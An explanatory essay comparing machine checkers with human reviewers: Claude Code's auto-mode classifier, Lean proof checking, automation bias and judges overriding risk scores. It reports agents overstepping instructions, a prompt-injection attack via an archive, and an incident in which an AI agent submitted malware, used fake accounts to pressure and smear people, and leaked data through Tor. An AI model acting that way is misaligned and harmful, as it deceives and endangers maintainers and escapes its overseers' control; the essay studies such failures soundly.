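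Anthropic's engineers describe a decision with two stages. The model first gives a yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it answers "block", it reasons through the same material before making a final decision. Most commands pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning delays only a few. In the branch example, the classifier should block the command because the request was vague and the deletion is irreversible.

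The agent then looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. The user can also find the command in a list of recent denials and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action at the prompt. If there is no user to ask, the agent continues without the blocked action.

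People set part of the standard the classifier applies. Anthropic explains that an organisation can list the code repositories and services it trusts, and add rules that force a human check. If a user types "don't push", the classifier will treat that as a reason to block uploads until the user withdraws the instruction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

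Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the second stage also raised the share of dangerous commands let through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier did better in Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

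In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

If 50 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would block about 42 of them, along with 40 harmless commands. If only one were dangerous, nearly every block would be a mistake. A programmer can tolerate that, because the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrong block. Wrong blocks would be a bigger problem for the benefits agency, because they could delay a family's payment.

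### Proofs that a small program can check

A checkable certificate is evidence that a system supplies with its answer so that a simple program can verify the answer. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can supply the factors 83 and 97. Anyone can multiply them and confirm the claim without knowing how the person found them.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Every proof has to pass Lean's kernel, a small program that *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as the trusted component around which the rest of Lean is built. Whoever writes a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel should reject any step that breaks Lean's rules.

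In November 2026, machine checking let mathematicians accept a proof that none of them had read in full. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, and a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on 21 November.

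Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem matched that statement exactly. Several checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers used an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

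The checking was also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports tests run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of release. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof.

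These checks established that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Mathematicians can study the ideas afterwards, perhaps from the roughly 76,000-line version that another Anthropic employee released five days later. Someone refused benefits would get little from a certificate like this, because an appeal needs reasons that a person can understand and dispute.

### What people still had to read

The kernel can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a deliberate mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. The flawed formal version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed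 statement, though nobody could prove it.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long. In words, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before the proof appeared, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof.

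Even that line needed a correction. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version did not exclude s = 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so it assigns one there. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless.

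Other statements take far more reading. One AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The post also looks at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that Lean had checked the code could easily have assumed so.

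### Why certificates rarely reach law and policy

A benefits agency could use certificates for part of its work. If households must earn less than $2,000 a month to qualify, the software can list the wages it added up, and a small program can verify the total, though a certificate can't prove that the wage records are genuine. But the law may also excuse a late claim for "good cause", and no formal statement covers everything a court would accept as good cause. If the agency wrote its own list of good causes, a certificate could prove that a decision followed the list, but not that it followed the law.

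Even mathematical prose is hard to translate reliably. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in such prose is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This result rules out a method that works for every text, but people can still translate a particular statement correctly, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. Law is probably harder to translate, because legislators often choose vague words such as "reasonable" so that courts can apply them to cases nobody foresaw.

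The same difficulty arises with rules for coding agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language. An automated classification suggested that the program's built-in permission rules could fully enforce only 16.6% of these instructions, and human labels suggest that this figure is too high. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for instance, requires checking a file's contents, which permission patterns don't do.

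Certificates are more practical when an organisation writes its policy in a formal language from the start. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has one called Cedar for stating who may access what. According to Lean's website, AWS proves security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then compares the model's behaviour with the deployed software's. Somebody still has to decide who should have access. For most legal and policy decisions, a machine checker would have to be a judging model, which makes errors.

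### Shared blind spots

If a checker has the same misunderstanding as the system it checks, it will approve the resulting mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models grading other models' answers marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. As a result, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, people may rely more on machine checkers just as the checkers become less independent, and adding another checker would then help less.

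One remedy is to use different models for the two roles. Auto mode partly does this, since the classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 whichever model the user chooses for the agent. But Anthropic makes both, and a user who picks Sonnet 5 has the same model in both roles. Changing vendors may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated, even across vendors. Some of that correlation may come from unclear grading criteria or disagreement among the human graders, which the study could not separate from other causes.

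Giving the checker different information may help more. Auto mode's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so the agent's excuse for a bad command can't affect its decision. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and command results made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped.

The research on shared errors is also based on models answering questions and grading work, which differs from checking commands. An agent might delete shared branches to finish its job, but the same model could still object if asked only whether the user had agreed to the deletion. Shared blind spots are therefore probably more dangerous when the agent has a fact wrong than when it exceeds its authority.

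### Auditing the checker

A proof checker applies fixed rules, but its code can contain bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted proof that supposedly refuted the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of an independent checker called nanoda. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

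In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the episode to question the value of second checkers, and knew of no case of one catching an error that the kernel had passed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI researcher had used AI to find several more bugs in the kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, because an up-to-date second checker would have stopped anyone who tried to use those bugs to pass off a false theorem, though nobody had.

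*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers have since used Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, to write a checker called con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so confidence in con-leche still depends partly on the older checker, as well as on the set theory that the proof assumes and the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. To reduce the last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language. A false proof would now have to get past several checkers with different weaknesses.

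Nobody can give a similar proof for auto mode, because nobody has a formal definition of a dangerous command. An auditor has to test it, and can't tell from the commands it blocks how many dangerous ones it misses. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of the dangerous ones. About one allowed command in 5,900 would then be dangerous, and an auditor would have to read about 17,600 allowed commands for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing with planted dangerous commands takes much less work, though they may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

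Audits of a judging model also go out of date, because a result for one version may not hold for the next. Anthropic has changed the classifier's rules many times. For example, earlier versions blocked every direct upload to a project's main branch, while current ones allow most of them.

### When the seller builds the checker

Anthropic sells Claude Code, builds its checker and has paid for much of the testing. It has good reason to catch dangerous commands, because a disaster would hurt the company, but also to avoid annoying customers with interruptions. The second stage of the classifier reflects that compromise, since it blocks fewer safe commands but lets more dangerous ones through. A bank might not want that compromise, even if most users would.

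Outside testing is one safeguard. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test its classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that it had never shared, so Anthropic could not simply adjust the classifier to pass. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

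Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the test shows that the models resisted these attacks but is little evidence of how much the checker added.

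Independent testers found more serious problems. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17% on tasks that were deliberately unclear about what the agent was allowed to do. Ordinary use should therefore produce fewer misses. But some misses happened because agents can do damage by editing files, which the classifier mostly doesn't check.

In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. The classifier does not receive the contents of downloaded files, which probably made the attack harder to catch.

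Anthropic's Claude also helped to produce the Riemann proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it. But anyone with a large enough computer could run the proof through checkers that Anthropic had not built, so nobody had to take the company's word for the result. Outsiders can test auto mode by attacking it as users, but they can't repeat Anthropic's tests on its employees' private sessions. A large customer or a regulator could ask for independent tests that use secret attacks and are repeated whenever the checker changes substantially. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

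## Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes changes themselves assumes that people will recognise a dangerous command when they read it. Requiring a person to decide before the system acts depends on this being true at least most of the time. Sceptics of required review think people usually miss dangerous commands, and supporters of machine checkers say software detects more of them than people do.

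### One dangerous command per session

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

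The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
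| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The two checks together would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier would have stopped 800 that the testers missed. The testers would have stopped only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 if the two had failed independently. Commands that were hard for the classifier were apparently also harder for people than most. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a person will catch what a machine checker misses. However, the testers were at a disadvantage because they weren't working on their own project, and knowing the project is a user's main advantage over the classifier.

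Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue. If they had all kept up the early rate, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, which accounts for only 36 of the 910 misses. If a company only halved the number of prompts, its reviewers would probably still approve at least five in six dangerous commands. Some of the decline may not be fatigue, because testers who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

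People may protect their own work better than the trial suggests, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The trial covered only one kind of error, a single command that was dangerous by itself, so it doesn't show how often people notice a command that looks ordinary but is wrong given what came before.

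Anthropic was also testing its own product, and a company that builds a classifier to block certain kinds of command may think of the same kinds when it designs a test. On the 52 real cases of overstepping described earlier, the classifier blocked 83%, slightly less than in the trial. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is very wide. Even at three times the testers' rate, real users would catch only 41%.

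Anthropic gives no false override rate for the testers, so the trial doesn't show how many harmless commands they refused for each dangerous one they caught. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions.

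### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, possibly because plans are better suited to review. A plan describes the whole task before the agent starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt shows one technical step, and Anthropic estimates that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. A developer who spent ten seconds on each of 100 prompts would use nearly 17 minutes, enough to spend more than five minutes on each of three plans.

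The two rejection rates don't prove that people catch more errors in plans, because people also reject harmless plans, and agents probably propose unwelcome approaches much more often than they issue dangerous commands. Most rejected prompts may also be harmless. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. In 100,000 prompts, they would reject about 3,000, of which only 14 would be dangerous. A fairer test would plant a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people object.

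Reviewing plans also doesn't protect users from an agent that departs from the plan. In the example of the old branches, a plan to delete matching branches from the shared server would have given the user a good chance to object, but a plan to "remove old branches" would not, because it is as vague as the original request. Users who switch from approving commands to approving plans therefore still need a deny rule or a machine checker for the commands.

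Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

These habits make it harder to interpret Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions. The company studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

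This comparison was observational, so it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have had the higher rate of serious harm among all sessions. Anthropic found the same gap at every level of severity, so the result is less likely to depend on where the company drew the line for serious harm, but this doesn't rule out the effects of users choosing their mode or of different flagging rates.

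### Defects that pass the tests

Defects in finished code can be much harder to find than a dangerous command, which is on the screen when the reviewer approves it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent wrote correct code. In others it introduced either a defect that made the project's automated checks fail or a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and typed, their heart signals and how confident they felt.

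Participants easily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misinterpreted evidence of it. An employer monitoring their activity could therefore have seen plenty of reviewing without learning whether any of it was useful.

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, some of whom said they recognised a lapse only after something went wrong. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. Others knew they weren't checking, because they were in a hurry or thought the task wasn't worth the effort. Several said they checked less once the tool had done well for a while. That can be sensible when little is at stake, but a good record doesn't rule out a hidden defect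 in the next piece of work.

These findings suggest that organisations should put more effort into making errors visible than into telling reviewers to look harder. At the benefits agency, a second program could add up each claimant's wages and display any mismatch with the first program's total. The reviewer would then know which claims to open and where to look. This works only for errors that somebody knows how to test for, so it would not catch a poor judgement about whether a claimant had good cause to apply late.

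### When neither answer is wrong

Expert reviewers have an even harder job when an AI system makes a defensible choice that they might not have made themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, which required them to make four technical decisions and then recommend expanding the programme or ending it (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For example, they could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per dollar of operating cost.

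Each decision had two reasonable options. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Sessions lasted about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

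On the four technical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had registered four estimates in a public analysis plan. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent's preference had no effect.

| What the agent's preference could change | Estimated effect | p-value |
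|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four technical decisions | +72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The first estimate restates the 86% figure. If analysts pick an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when the agent opposes it, the difference is 72 points. The second and third estimates are too uncertain to rule out chance. But the agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the earlier choices. In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

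The analysts' own explanations revealed little of this influence. Most correctly recalled afterwards which options they had chosen, and 52% considered the final recommendation mainly their own work. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that none suspected the agent's preferences had been assigned, and that those who always followed it were as confident as the rest. This could make it hard for a court to tell whether a loan officer really exercised judgement over a credit score, because the officer could give sincere, well-argued reasons that came entirely from the machine.

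The 86% doesn't measure missed errors, because someone with no view on two good options loses nothing by accepting a suggestion. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The trial had only 50 participants and one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and almost a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. Seventeen participants had already started when the researchers registered their plan. The agent had instructions to take a side, which may have made it more persuasive than usual.

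An ordinary agent has preferences too. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used it, they might make the same choices while each believed their judgement was independent. Reviewers who looked only for mistakes would find none in any single analysis.

### Experienced professionals

Greater expertise might not have protected the analysts. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, 50 professional mammography readers examined breast images with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. They may have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was there. Six readers is a small sample, though, and if the researchers chose them for their high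 scores without the software, their scores would probably have dropped somewhat on a second reading anyway.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer. Those doctors saw an answer and could accept or reject it. The system in the 2026 trial also gave arguments for its answer and carried out the work, so it had more ways to influence the analysts.

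People also defer to first suggestions from other people. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed students. Psychologists call this anchoring. The students admitted the influence, but most of the estate agents denied it and credited the property's features or their own judgement. Anchoring probably affected the analysts too, because on 77% of decisions the AI agent stated its preference before they had taken a position. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a tendency to stay close to whatever answer comes first.

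### A maintainer who refused

People sometimes catch a serious problem before it causes harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was testing the hacking abilities of AI models with their usual safety filters switched off. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept.

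The maintainer recognised the problem and refused the code, according to an institute statement quoted by Out-Law News, a legal news service. The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had warned that the change contained a program for installing malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent responded by using a separate fake account to discredit Demir.

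Here the human in the loop did the job properly under deliberate pressure. But the conditions were more favourable than in Anthropic's trial. The change came from a stranger, and the maintainer probably had no work waiting on it. Someone who wanted nothing from the agent had also examined the code and explained what was wrong with it. A programmer who answers prompts from their own coding agent has none of these advantages.

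An automated alert brought the problem to the attention of staff at the AI Security Institute. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute says its team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but by then agents had been taking unauthorised actions for up to three days. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, there were 19 such instances in 122 test runs, with no known real-world harm. One refusal is some evidence that reviewers can stop a capable AI system from getting something past them, but it can't establish how often maintainers catch malicious code.

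### Explanations, training, delay and planted errors

Explanations from the machine may not help reviewers catch its errors, because they can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding when AI agents are reliable enough to use, cites research concluding that people and AI need more than explanations to outperform either alone. The analysts' trial suggests that one-sided explanations are part of the problem. The agent explained its preference honestly but rarely mentioned why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and many analysts adopted its arguments. Human reviewers might do better if, like auto mode's classifier, they judged the proposed action without seeing the agent's argument for it, at least at first.

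Turner recommends instructing an agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might disagree. Such an explanation could help reviewers by giving them something to compare, but the trial didn't test it.

A reviewer could also form a view before hearing the agent's. KIberblick reports that when the agent in the trial opposed a position analysts had already taken, 40% kept their position and 60% switched to the agent's. Across all decisions, analysts rejected the agent's option only 14% of the time. This is limited evidence that committing to a view first helps, because these analysts chose for themselves when to take a position and may have been more confident or better informed to begin with.

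The case for training is mixed at best. Green found that automation bias can persist after training, and teaching people about the bias is unlikely to change the behaviour of those who already know they aren't checking. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to recognise their own fatigue, which might help late in a session, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands early on too. Training people to recognise dangerous commands seems more promising, because even an alert reviewer can't see the danger in a command they don't understand.

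Forced delay has weaker support. In the search experiments described earlier, making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. A permission prompt already waits until the user answers, so users who approve a command in a second are choosing not to use the time they have. If they had to wait ten seconds, they might read the command, but they could just as easily look at something else. A delay should work better if the reviewer has to do something during it, such as state what the command will delete.

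Planting errors has the best support, though mainly as a way to measure whether reviewers notice mistakes. Anthropic's trial used planted errors and exposed a failure that could only be suspected from a 97% approval rate. Planting may also improve detection if reviewers learn straight away what they missed. In the laboratory, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. Seeing that they have just approved a planted error might also make reviewers more careful, as an invented article did for one user, but Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell from their interviews whether such care lasts.

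Most of this evidence comes from people who were not doing their ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory, which leaves a gap between the studies and what supervisors do at work. Organisations can close some of that gap by testing their own reviewers. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 14% of planted errors, and the company wants to know whether a new training course doubles that rate. It would need about 130 planted errors before the course and 130 after for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If 20 reviewers each received one planted error a week, each round would take about six and a half weeks.

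## Do results improve when people can override the machine?

A company's reviewers could catch twice the share of planted errors and still make results worse, because they may also change more correct outputs. By the earlier arithmetic, review reduces errors only if c/s exceeds (1 − e)/e, where c is the catch rate, s is the false override rate, and e is the machine's error rate. Planted errors measure only c. To find out whether overriding helps, researchers have to compare a person and a machine working together with each working alone.

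### People and machines in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that compared humans and AI working together with each working alone. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks could be averaged. On average, the combination did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

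| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| The same, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |

AI advice therefore usually helped people, but when the AI alone outperformed the person, adding the person usually made its results worse. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the findings apply fairly directly to reviewers.

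In one set of experiments, an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone were right about 55% of the hotel reviews. With the AI's help they reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. With the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Because the AI was wrong 27% of the time in both tasks, people could improve on its results only if the share of its errors they corrected was more than 2.7 times the share of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones. To reach 90% on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have changed more than 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and a larger share if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good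 at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI systems now outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, reviewers are making results worse in a growing number of workplaces. But the experiments provide little evidence about supervising an agent, because about 85% of the effects came from choices between fixed options. Results also varied widely between experiments, for mostly unexplained reasons.

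One possible reason is that participants had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

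The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30, again uncertain, while explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss of 0.31. Berger and colleagues think feedback helps people learn when to trust an explanation. That is plausible, but no study had randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

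The result also seems to conflict with the research on rare targets, in which feedback after every display made searchers less willing to report anything. The machine's error rate may explain the difference. People regularly learn from feedback when to doubt an AI that errs in 27% of cases, whereas at an error rate of 0.1% they mostly learn that there was nothing to find.

### Judges and risk scores

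A judge may hear that a defendant they released before trial was arrested again, but can never learn whether someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers lack the same information when they try to work out which decisions were mistakes.

A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided part of this problem. The PSA scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, using age and eight or so facts about their criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released, or a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return. The court gave judges the PSA only in cases whose number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Since nobody could choose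 a case's number, the two groups should have been alike.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). The PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, for example, the share who got signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of defendants committed new crimes in cases with the PSA and 27% in cases without it, a difference easily explained by chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly either.

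This null result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it seems. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even a perfect combination of judge and algorithm could hardly have improved outcomes.

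In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 interim cases from the trial to ask whether judges should simply have followed the PSA. Judges who didn't see its recommendation disagreed with it in 30% of cases, and those who saw it disagreed in about 24%. When judges without the PSA differed from it, the PSA was usually harsher, recommending cash bail in 195 of the 284 disagreements. Following it every time would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without bail. Llama 3, a 2024 language model since far surpassed, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts.

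In Dane County, judges outperformed the PSA, but they did no better with it than without it. This differs from the average laboratory result. Judges may have learned little from the PSA that they couldn't work out for themselves.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The result was the opposite in a large mid-Atlantic city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge's results with what the city's risk algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates match, a judge does not do worse than the algorithm on this test merely by being more lenient. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges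 to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

Judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

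The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the court's data. The two groups had similar politics, demographics and years of experience, though the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

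These explanations are only suggestive because the successful group was so small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report a sample of 62 judges in *Man and Machine*, so the top 10% is about six people. The test also counts only misconduct, so a judge who released a sick defendant out of mercy would look less skilled if the defendant then missed a court date. However, the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

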